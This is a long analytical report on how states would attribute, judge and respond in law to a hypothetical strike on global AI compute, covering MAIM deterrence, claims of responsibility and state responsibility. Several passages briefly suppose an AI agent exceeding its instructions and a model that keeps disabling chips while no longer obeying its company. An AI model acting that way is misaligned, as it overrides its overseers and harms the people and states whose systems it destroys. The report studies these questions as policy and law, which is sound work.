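The consequences may also come later. The developers might find evidence of the sabotage after a year, or an official might leak it. A government that had lost a lead in AI because of the sabotage might be angrier for having been deceived.

### Objections to MAIM, and the reply

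A state has to judge whether a project is dangerous before sabotaging it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough to make that judgement. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are easier to hide. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American competitors. Development is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it. Spying can itself cause a crisis, particularly if the target suspects that the spies are stealing technology as well as watching.

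Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. Or it might overlook a real attempt to build superintelligence. If each side believes the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

False alarms could be common because the retaliation threshold can be very low. It depends on B, the value of stopping a dangerous project, and C, the downside of sabotaging a harmless one. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will set B very high. If B is 99 times C, the government has reason to act when it sees just over a 1% chance that the project is dangerous. The victim of a mistaken attack would know that its own project was harmless and would see the sabotage as unprovoked.

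Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence, and that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that inspections, regular talks and an agreed escalation ladder would make mistakes less likely. This is a reasonable defence of those measures, but they require cooperation between governments that distrust each other, and inspections would do little about algorithms a laboratory kept secret.

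Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND point out that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so the state may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. David Abecassis thinks that AI systems might improve themselves so quickly, in days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this process taking months to years. They add that a state that ignored the threat would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

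They also reject the demand for exact red lines. They note that American generals have never specified how destructive a cyber attack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and that nobody seems to want to test the limit. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) offers some theoretical support for this view, finding that a defender can sometimes do better by sending unclear signals about its ability to retaliate. However, uncertainty about whether a state has already acted is harder to tolerate than uncertainty about when it would act.

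The dispute over attribution is the most relevant to an unclaimed strike. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that mutual assured destruction works because a victim would know who attacked and could reliably hit back, whereas a victim of AI sabotage might not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a state will hesitate to start a dangerous project if it expects someone to wreck it, no matter who.

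They are right about the decision to start a project. But the victim of sabotage also has to decide how to respond, and that depends on whom it blames. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn, in a passage about attacks on power and water systems, that uncertain attribution raises the risk of escalation between great powers. The reply also assumes at one point that the victim will know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can signal that a rival has crossed a line. An anonymous signal is easy to misread. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project as a warning, Washington might blame China or mistake the sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

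## Whether a claim of responsibility is believed

A public claim of responsibility gives governments a name and usually a motive, but they still have to judge whether it is true. Groups sometimes claim attacks they had no part in, and even a group that is truthful about its own role may be lying about who helped it.

### Why attackers claim or stay silent

In Poznansky and Perkoski's framework for cyberspace, attackers claim operations mainly to coerce a victim or to prove themselves. A state that wants to coerce others gains most from claiming publicly, because both the victim and bystanders learn what it can do. Criminals stay silent, partly so they can reuse the method. Perkoski told UConn Today that Russia would have gained little by claiming its alleged interference in the 2016 American election, because it wanted to influence events, not draw attention to a cause.

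The framework rests on examples, so for numbers we have to turn to terrorism. Researchers have records of tens of thousands of terrorist attacks, and groups usually don't claim them. Min (2013), in *Taking Responsibility*, examined 26,756 attacks from 1998 to 2011 and found that groups had claimed 13% of them. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026) puts the rate at 8 to 13% a year from 2018 to 2022. It rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, largely because of the Hamas attack on Israel and the fighting that followed. In the 1970s, the rate was about 60%.

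Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, argue that many attacks go unclaimed because of conflict between militant groups' leaders and fighters. Attacks on civilians tend to reduce support for a group, and fighters sometimes carry them out against orders, so leaders prefer to disown them. Groups claimed 16.5% of attacks on military and government targets and 11.6% of attacks on civilians. With other factors held constant, an attack on civilians was 29% less likely to be claimed. Between 2001 and 2011, the Taliban claimed 42% of its attacks on military and government targets and 27% of its attacks on civilians.

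Other influences are less certain. Min found that groups are more likely to claim suicide attacks and deadlier attacks, and less likely to claim attacks in the week before an election. In *When to take credit for terrorism*, a study of 160 countries, Kearns (2019) found that groups with competitors nearby claim more attacks, but Abrahms and Conrad found no consistent effect of competition.

These findings are mixed on whether an attacker would claim a strike on AI compute. Most of the victims would be private companies and their customers, which count as civilian targets in this research. Groups claimed only 15.4% of attacks that relied on concealment, a category that includes sabotage, but 23.2% of coordinated attacks, such as those on several sites at once. Groups with a limited, concrete aim also tend to claim more of their attacks. The Baloch Liberation Front, a separatist group in Pakistan,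 claimed 95.1% of its attacks. A developer that wanted only to stop dangerous AI would have such an aim, but unlike the separatists, it could not hide in remote terrain afterwards.

Attackers who stay silent can still be blamed. Kearns reports that outsiders attribute about half of all unclaimed attacks to a specific group, often on thin evidence. In Min's data, 69% of attributions for unclaimed attacks were uncertain, compared with 14% for claimed ones. The gap may partly reflect a habit of taking claims at face value.

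### Three questions that a claim raises

A government that hears a claim of responsibility has to judge whether the claimant carried out the strike, whether it acted alone, and whether it controls what happens next. Convincing proof that the claimant was involved can easily seem to answer all three questions.

Involvement is the easiest part of a claim to prove. The claimant can describe unpublished details of the strike, or release the key to an encrypted statement that it deposited with a third party beforehand. But this evidence does almost nothing to show whether the claimant had accomplices. Suppose a developer claims a strike, and a government starts with a 20% probability that the developer took no part, 40% that it acted alone, and 40% that it acted with its host state. The developer then reveals inside knowledge of the strike. The chance that it could do so is 90% if it took part,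 with or without help, and 5% if it did not.

| Explanation | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The developer took no part | 20% | 1% |
| The developer acted alone | 40% | 49% |
| The developer acted with its host state | 40% | 49% |

The government is almost certain that the developer was involved, but it still has no idea whether the host state was. The developer's claim to have acted alone does not help, because the developer would say so in either case. The proof of the developer's involvement may also be weaker than it looks, because a state that carried out the strike by itself could have given the developer the details.

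Whether the claimant controls the attackers is a separate question. According to Abrahms and Conrad, Taliban leaders could usually decide which attacks the organisation claimed but could not fully control which targets their fighters hit. The head of an AI developer might be in the same position if a few employees had acted in secret, or if an AI agent had gone beyond its instructions. A promise that the strike was over would mean little if the AI responsible was still running and no longer obeyed the company. The host state might also have seized the company by that evening, and someone else would then decide what happened next.

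### The Houthi claim over Abqaiq

The attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry in September 2019 raised all three questions. Within hours, the Houthis said they had sent ten drones to the oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in retaliation for the Saudi war in Yemen. Four days later, a Saudi military spokesman displayed wreckage and said the attackers had used 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. He said the weapons had come from the north, while Yemen is to the south. The French foreign minister said the Houthi claim lacked credibility.

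On 23 September the leaders of France, Germany and the United Kingdom joined Washington and Riyadh in blaming Iran. Their *Joint statement by the heads of state and government* (2019) said that Iran "bears responsibility" and that there was "no other plausible explanation". Their wording was more careful than that of the American secretary of state, who had called the attack an act of war by Iran. German Practice in International Law's *The distinction in international law between "bearing responsibility" and "being responsible"* (2019) distinguishes their phrase from a finding of legal responsibility.

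United Nations investigators later rejected the Houthi claim too. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020) found the Houthis unlikely to be responsible, because the weapons did not have the range to reach Abqaiq from Houthi territory. This finding concerns the launch site, so it does not strictly rule out Houthi involvement or establish who launched the weapons. The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* notes that the panel did not blame Iran. The United States nevertheless cited the findings as support for its own conclusion, according to Crisis Group.

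The panel's work on other attacks that year shows that a true claim may reveal little about accomplices. Cruise missiles of the type used at Abqaiq had also hit the airport at Abha, in south-western Saudi Arabia. Attacks with these missiles did seem to come from Yemen, so the Houthis were probably telling the truth about launching them. But the panel did not believe that anyone in Yemen had developed or built the missiles, and concluded that somebody had supplied them in violation of an arms embargo.

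The Houthis also had some control over what followed, whether or not they had attacked Abqaiq. Soon after the attack, they publicly offered a ceasefire. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen recorded no missile or drone attacks from Yemen into Saudi Arabia in October and November, and both sides said they were talking. Saudi Arabia had good reason to negotiate with the Houthis even if it thought their claim was false, although the Houthis could not promise anything on Iran's behalf.

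### A developer suspected of covering for its government

If an American developer claimed a global strike, Beijing would probably suspect the developer of covering for Washington, much as Washington suspected the Houthis of covering for Iran. A private claimant would be very useful to a government that wanted to destroy China's AI compute, because it could make retaliation against that government less likely. The West Point cadets were much less willing to attack Iran when it had acted through insurgents.

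An open claim of responsibility may not mean that the attacker acted independently. According to Small Wars Journal, sponsors press groups to preserve deniability in exchange for support. But Abrahms and Conrad found that groups with a state sponsor were, if anything, slightly more likely to claim attacks, although the result was statistically weak. A sponsor that expects suspicion may prefer its proxy to claim the attack and take the blame.

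The developer would find it very hard to prove its independence. Its staff and records would be in the United States, and American officials would control access to them. If those officials condemned the strike and arrested the company's leaders, Beijing might dismiss the arrests as staged. Washington would be at least as suspicious of a Chinese developer, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

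Evidence would be more persuasive if the host state had not arranged it. If Chinese intelligence had intercepted American officials asking one another in alarm what had happened, Beijing might believe that the strike had surprised them. It would also help if foreign investigators could question the developer's staff without American officials in the room. Few governments would allow that during a crisis, and a refusal would look suspicious even if the government's real concern was to protect other secrets. Even if the facts were settled, there would still be a dispute about whether the host state was legally responsible for what the company did.

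### The CrowdStrike admission

Some admissions of responsibility are believed within hours. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and broadcasters. People wondered whether they were under attack. About five and a half hours after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote online that the outage was "not a security incident or cyberattack" and that the company had found the fault and released a fix. Governments and most of the affected companies accepted the explanation that day, though some conspiracy theories persisted.

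Engineers in many countries could check Kurtz's account themselves, because they had the defective file on their own machines and the machines started again once they deleted it. The admission also hurt CrowdStrike, whose shares fell 11% that day and whose customer Delta Air Lines later sued it. In August the company explained in detail that the update had made its software look for a 21st input when another part of the program supplied only 20.

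A developer that claimed sole responsibility for a strike would have few of these advantages. CrowdStrike needed to show that a particular file crashed computers, which anyone with a copy could test. The developer would need to show that nobody else took part, which no file can prove. It would also have a motive to lie, because it might want to protect its government or employees. And it might refuse to publish a full account of the strike to keep others from repeating it, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

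An admission of an accident can also be false. A saboteur inside CrowdStrike could have made the same error on purpose, and the file would have looked identical. People believed the error was accidental mainly because software companies often make careless mistakes and nothing else that day suggested an attack. If chips from several manufacturers failed at once, one manufacturer's admission would explain only the failure of its own chips.

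### False claims

*Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) describes four ways groups deceive people about attacks. A group may claim an attack by someone else, carry out an attack and blame a rival, blame a rival for an attack that neither may have carried out, or say nothing about its own attack. American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014) explains that groups make false claims to appear more dangerous than they are, or to stop a competitor from showing its strength.

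In the cases for which Abrahms and Conrad had data, more than one group claimed responsibility for 15% of attacks on military and government targets and 9% of attacks on civilians. In some of these cases, more than one claim may have been true, since groups can work together. Taliban leaders also took credit for attacks by the Haqqani network, a closely allied group.

If an obscure group falsely claimed responsibility for a global strike, others would remain under almost as much suspicion, because few people would think the group capable of it. A false claim from a leading AI developer could divert investigators for months and give the real attacker time to destroy evidence. If that claim was discredited, people would probably most suspect whoever the developer seemed to be protecting. The Houthi claim did not stop other governments from blaming Iran, and it may have made Iran look guiltier,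 because people asked whom the Houthis were lying for.

Someone may also issue a claim in another group's name. Two days after bombs killed more than 55 people in Damascus in May 2012, a video appeared claiming responsibility in the name of the al-Nusra Front, a little-known jihadist group. Within days the group said the video was fake. Islamic State later avoided this problem by announcing its attacks only through a few outlets it controlled, according to Macau Daily Times. An AI developer could disown a forgery quickly, but a convincing video of its chief executive taking responsibility might circulate for hours first, while governments were deciding whom to blame.

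### Late claims

Osama bin Laden at first denied involvement in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks* notes that he waited almost two months before claiming them for al-Qaeda. By then the United States had been bombing Afghanistan for weeks. His delay did not mislead anyone for long, because American officials had suspected al-Qaeda from the first day. After a strike on global AI compute, they might have no obvious suspect, and an innocent country could suffer retaliation while the attacker was still deciding whether to claim responsibility.

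A late claim is also harder to verify. Small Wars Journal notes that groups gain credibility by speaking first, and that a prompt claim is hard to fake. After six months of investigations and leaks, anyone could repeat the main facts of a strike, so a genuine claimant would have to produce something that investigators had kept secret or missed.

The timing of a claim might make people doubt it. If Washington were close to retaliating against China and a small Chinese company announced that it had acted alone, many Americans would assume that Beijing had told it to take the blame. The company might be telling the truth and have come forward to prevent a war, but its claim would have been easier to believe if it had made it on the first day.

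### Claims under a pseudonym

The "Guardians of Peace" never had to prove who they were, because Sony knew they had its emails and financial records. Poznansky and Perkoski treat this as blackmail, which can succeed anonymously as long as the victim knows the blackmailer has the stolen material. A pseudonymous claimant would be in a weaker position after a strike on AI compute, because the damage would show that somebody had carried out a strike, but not that the claimant had.

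Even a pseudonymous claimant with real evidence may be a front for a state. In June 2016 someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 said he was a lone hacker who had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers. He published genuine internal documents, so he evidently had access to stolen material. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking and said the officers had invented him.

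A pseudonym can also direct suspicion at a particular third party. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the "CyberCaliphate" took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. About two months later, French investigators were looking at a Russian group instead. After a global strike, a statement that borrowed the language of AI safety could cast suspicion on researchers who had only written about pivotal acts. Police would probably search their homes and computers, and a search that found nothing would not rule them out as the statement's authors.

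## When a state answers in law for a strike by a company

If governments believe a developer's claim that it carried out a strike, they will next ask whether its host state is legally responsible. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its own officials and armed forces do, but normally not for what a company does, even if the company is very large or sells to the army.

Lawyers look for the exceptions in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles, by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. A state is responsible for an act only if the act breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the act legally counts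 as the state's own. Lawyers can therefore find that a strike is attributable to no state even when investigators are certain that a company carried it out. The rest of this section assumes that a strike would be unlawful if a state carried it out, although whether a strike could ever be lawful is disputed.

### When a company's act becomes the state's

Under Article 5, a company's act counts as the state's if the law has given the company governmental authority and the company was using it at the time. The Commission mentions a railway company with police powers, whose state answers for its policing but not for its ticket sales. An AI developer would be similar if its government had authorised it to disable hostile computers abroad. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would have let the president commission private operators against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once commissioned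 privateers. The state would answer for a developer with such a commission even if the developer attacked more than it was allowed to, because Article 7 covers agents who exceed their authority.

Article 8 applies to a company that has no official powers but acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the act in question. Suppose an intelligence agency asks a developer to test on isolated machines whether its model can disable a certain chip, and the developer's staff then use the model against the whole world. The agency's instruction did not cover that use. In the Commission's view, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally bear the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully.

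The answer would probably be different if officials had been running the model themselves and it had gone beyond their instructions. Their state would then be responsible for the model's actions, much as it is for those of soldiers who disobey orders, although no international court has yet decided such a case about an AI agent.

State ownership is not enough to make a state legally responsible for a company's acts either. After the Iranian revolution, Iran's national oil company seized an American firm's property. A tribunal held that the seizure was not attributable to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to bring it about.

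### How much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States funded, armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses of civilians. The court found that the contras' heavy dependence on American money did not make them American agents. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

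In 1999, the appeal judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić. They held that a state is responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of the group. Paying and equipping the group is not enough. The state must also help plan and supervise its military operations, though it need not direct each one. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. Lawyers for a country hit by a strike might argue for the looser test, since an AI developer is at least as well organised as a militia.

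The ICJ rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys. Serbia had long financed and supplied those forces, but the Court found no proof that it had given instructions for the killings or effectively controlled them. The Court therefore did not hold Serbia responsible for the genocide itself, though it found that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide. The judges thought the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether an armed conflict is international, which was the issue in Tadić's case.

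An injured state would therefore need evidence about the strike itself, such as proof that officials ordered it or chose the targets. A long history of contracts between the developer and the defence ministry would not be enough. The evidence would also have to be strong. In the Bosnian case, the Court said that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" proof. The Court might accept weaker proof in a case about damaged hardware, but a government that was 69% sure would be unlikely to win.

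### Approval after the event

Under Article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. The ICJ found no proof that the militants were acting for Iran when they broke in, although Iran had failed in its separate duty to protect the embassy. On 17 November Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the former shah and his property. The Court held that this approval and the decision to continue the occupation made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

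A state does not become legally responsible for a company's strike just by praising it. The Commission distinguishes adoption from mere support or endorsement, and governments often endorse things they did not do. A president who said the world was safer after a strike would cause outrage abroad but would probably not make the strike an act of state.

The abduction of Adolf Eichmann shows how unclear the line between private and state action can be. In May 1960 a group of Israelis seized Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and flew him to Israel. When Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, described the captors as volunteers, though they were Israeli intelligence officers. The Council asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation", which implied that it thought the government had at least known of the plan and consented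 to it. Israel expressed regret but kept Eichmann, and the two governments declared the matter closed in August. A host state might similarly disown a company's strike but keep what it gained from it.

### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A government that had no control over a company may still be at fault for letting it act. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them, because it watched the channel closely, and that it should have warned the ships. The judges said every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

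The judges also held that control of a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there. But because the state in control often holds most of the evidence, they let Britain rely on inference. The same allowance would help a country trying to prove what officials in Washington or Beijing had known.

States have also answered for harm that private companies caused across a border. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in the state of Washington. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the early damage and to submit the rest to arbitration. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 and held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct. Canada had consented to the arbitration, but a government accused of failing to stop an AI company might well refuse.

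Lawyers call the duty in the Corfu Channel case "due diligence", and states disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study by an international group of experts, treats it as binding. So does *Due diligence*, an online guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn that sponsored the manual. The guide describes a duty of conduct, which a government meets by making a reasonable effort to stop an attack, even if the attack succeeds.

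Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands accept due diligence as a binding duty. CCDCOE notes that Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have instead described it as a voluntary norm of responsible state behaviour. Israel has argued that the duty developed largely in environmental law, where governments usually oversee the polluter, whereas cyberspace is mostly in private hands. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of due diligence. It is also the country most likely to face a claim under that duty, since most of the leading AI developers are American.

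Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* that states are bound by a patchwork of older duties to protect others, which apply whatever technology someone uses to do harm. They reject the assumption that states have either a special duty for cyberspace or none at all. Their argument seems especially strong for a strike that physically wrecked a data centre, since the Corfu Channel judges did not limit the duty to mines. One proposal would also treat due diligence as a test of attribution, so that a host state that knowingly failed to act would answer for the strike itself as well as for its own failure. Few governments are likely to accept so much liability.

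### One strike in three versions

Suppose an American developer uses its best model to disable AI chips around the world, including those in a French company's data centre near Paris. The developer publicly claims responsibility for the strike that evening. No American official ordered it and no law authorised it, so what the United States owes France depends on what officials knew and what they do next.

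If the government knew nothing, the strike is not attributable to the United States. The government also hasn't failed in due diligence, unless it should have known about the strike. The Tallinn experts would say it should have known if a reasonable government would have noticed the preparations. Its position can change within hours, because officials know about the strike once they hear the developer's announcement. If the model is still disabling chips at that point, they must take whatever steps are feasible to stop it.

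Suppose an employee had warned a federal agency nine days before the strike, and officials did nothing because they thought the company was bluffing. The strike would still be the company's act, but France would say that the United States had broken its own duty. The United States would reply that no such duty exists in cyberspace, or that a vague warning did not amount to knowledge of the strike.

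Even if France won that argument, it might not get much money. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because nobody had shown that the killings would have stopped if Serbia had done its duty. Albania did have to pay, since a simple warning could have kept the destroyers out of the minefield. France's claim would be stronger if American officials could have cut the developer's access to its rented servers, and weaker if the model was already running in a dozen countries.

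Finally, suppose the government knew nothing about the strike beforehand, but the next morning the president says that the company acted for the nation and tells it to keep the model running so that it can disable replacement chips. Everything the company does on that order is attributable to the United States under Article 8. The United States has probably also adopted the original strike under Article 11. The ICJ did not decide whether Khomeini's approval applied retroactively to the first day of the embassy occupation, but the Commission thinks that a clear and unqualified adoption should normally apply retroactively.

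The law would be much harder to apply if the president condemned the strike, arrested the company's directors and had the army take over the model. If the army switched the model off, the United States would not have adopted the strike as its own. If the army kept it ready for use but never used it, France would see the US government keeping the weapon that had just been used against France. Possession alone would probably not make the United States legally responsible for the original strike, though it would be responsible for any later use.

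France's claim would cover only a small part of the damage. Most AI compute is in the United States, and damage that an American company does to American property on American soil is a matter for American courts. Malaysia could complain about an attack on a data centre in its territory, but if American companies owned the machines, only the United States could claim on their behalf. The French company would normally have to try the American courts before France could take up its claim for compensation, but France could claim for the violation of its own sovereignty without waiting.

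### What Washington's ties to AI developers would prove

Lawyers for an injured state would search the developer's dealings with its government for evidence of control. If the developer were American, they would have many dealings from 2026 to examine.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order also rules out reading these provisions as authority for compulsory licensing.

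Ten days later the government used a stronger power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Access resumed on 1 July.

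The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department often uses that law to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence for certain sales to China, but the department had never issued such a broad order.

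Two weeks later another developer, OpenAI, limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a general launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law behind it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that the voluntary framework was still unpublished in October.

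The government has also tried to influence research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked developers to pause their work on breaking encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced no pause and had said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

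This power is considerable, but it is mostly the power to inspect, delay and forbid. Governments have similar powers over drug companies and airlines, and nobody thinks a badly tested drug is an act of the state that licensed it. To meet the effective control test, France would have to show that officials directed the strike. A request to stop doing something is, if anything, evidence against direction, especially if the company was free to refuse.

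There is also evidence of open conflict between Anthropic and the US government. R Street reports that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic went to court. A company that is suing its government is hard to portray as that government's agent. Yet within the same year Anthropic was consulting the government closely about cryptography. Because a developer can act independently on one matter and cooperate on another, there is good reason for the legal test to be whether the state controlled the particular act.

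The same ties would be much more useful to France in a due diligence claim. If NSA officials had tested a model and knew it could disable chips, the government could hardly say that nobody foresaw the danger. But France would have to prove more than knowledge of what the model could do. It would need to show something closer to knowledge that the developer planned to use it. France could ask a court to infer this from the circumstances, as Britain did over the mines, and the secrecy of the framework might make judges more willing to do so.

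The June order is also evidence that the government could have acted quickly, because a leading developer responded by withdrawing two products within hours. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that the order showed the government had enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. France could say that a government with such power had no excuse for inaction. But the order controlled who could use the models, and Anthropic's American staff could presumably keep running them inside the company. Stopping a developer from misusing its own model would probably require a court order or a police raid.

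The same applies to other countries. After a strike by a Chinese developer, Washington would certainly cite China's law on assisting intelligence work, but a general duty to assist does not prove that officials asked for help with that strike.

### What an injured state may do in return

An injured state can always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary cooperation, without proof of responsibility. It can also demand that a responsible state stop the wrongful conduct and repair the damage.

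If the responsible state refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The Articles allow them only against the responsible state, and only to make it meet its obligations, not to punish it. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must not involve the use of force. Before taking them, the injured state must normally ask the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime.

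In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am passengers change to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris. The United States thought a treaty allowed the change, and moved to bar Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal accepted the American measure as proportionate, although it would have cost Air France more than Pan Am had lost, because the tribunal also weighed the principle at stake.

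In the hypothetical, if the president had ordered the company to keep disabling chips, France could disrupt the American servers running the model, provided it did not use force. If the American government had known and done nothing, France believes it could also take countermeasures, since its official position, according to CCDCOE, is that a failure of due diligence can justify them. A government that regards due diligence as voluntary could not consistently agree. If American officials had not known and acted promptly once they found out, France would have no grounds for countermeasures.

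France could still plead necessity, which does not depend on anyone's guilt. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. This might excuse cutting off an American server while it was still attacking French hospitals' computers, but it would not excuse doing so a month later.

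Countermeasures are also risky for the state that takes them. If France acted against the United States and the United States later proved not to be responsible, France would itself have broken the law, even if its mistake was honest. A government that relied on a false claim of responsibility would be in the same position. A state also may not enter another country's territory without permission to look for proof. After the destroyers were hit, the Royal Navy swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The ICJ held Albania responsible for the explosions, but in the same judgment it held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

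### Force against the company's home country

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A strike on AI compute might not count as an armed attack, particularly if it killed nobody. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts disagreed on whether Stuxnet was one, even though it did physical damage. A strike that destroyed data centres with explosives would be much easier to classify as an armed attack than one that left chips intact but unusable.

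States disagree about whether the victim of an armed attack by a company may use force in the territory of the company's host state. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence without saying that a state had to be responsible. Some governments now argue that a victim state may act against a private group wherever the local government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States told the UN in September 2014 that this justified bombing Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent, and Australia and Turkey later made similar arguments.

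Other governments reject this. Brazil and Mexico have objected to it at the UN, and the ICJ has described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. After Colombia bombed a rebel camp in Ecuador in March 2008, the Organization of American States found that the bombing had violated Ecuador's sovereignty. France's position on cyber attacks is that a state's failure or inability to stop private attackers does not create an exception to the ban on force, and it rejects the broader right of self-defence that most of the Tallinn experts supported.

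Even on the broader view, the victim may use force only if it is necessary. If the host state has arrested the developer's leaders and switched off the model, it is evidently willing and able to deal with them. If the strike is over and nobody can repeat it, there is nothing left to defend against, and an air raid would be illegal retaliation. The argument for force is strongest when the model is still attacking and the host state refuses to act or has lost control of the model.

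As the host state, the United States would find that its doubts about due diligence helped it resist a claim for compensation, but its support for the "unwilling or unable" argument would give other countries a legal case for using force on American soil, though few would dare. Those countries would also struggle to get a ruling, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction and both can veto Security Council resolutions. In practice, these rules would mostly affect how governments justified their decisions and how many allies they could persuade.

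### How a coalition shares responsibility

If several states jointly order a company to carry out a strike, the strike is attributable to each of them. Under Article 47, an injured state can pursue any one of them, but it cannot recover more than its total loss. Nauru, for example, sued only Australia over phosphate mining that had ruined much of the island while Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly administered it. The ICJ allowed the case to go ahead in 1992, and Australia settled the following year for A$107 million, to which the other two states later contributed.

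The Articles do not settle whether one member of a coalition would have to pay for all the damage. The legal scholar André Nollkaemper and colleagues have proposed that it should when the members together caused an injury that cannot be divided among them. A small country that had joined for political reasons might then face claims many times larger than its budget.

Under Article 16, a state that only helped is responsible for its assistance if it knew the circumstances and if the act would have been unlawful had it carried out the act itself. In April 1986 American bombers flew from British bases to attack Libya, and Libya said that Britain shared the responsibility. Britain did not deny helping, but answered that the raid was lawful self-defence. A government that supplied intelligence for a strike on AI compute, or let a coalition use its networks, would probably have to argue, as Britain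 did, that the strike itself was lawful.

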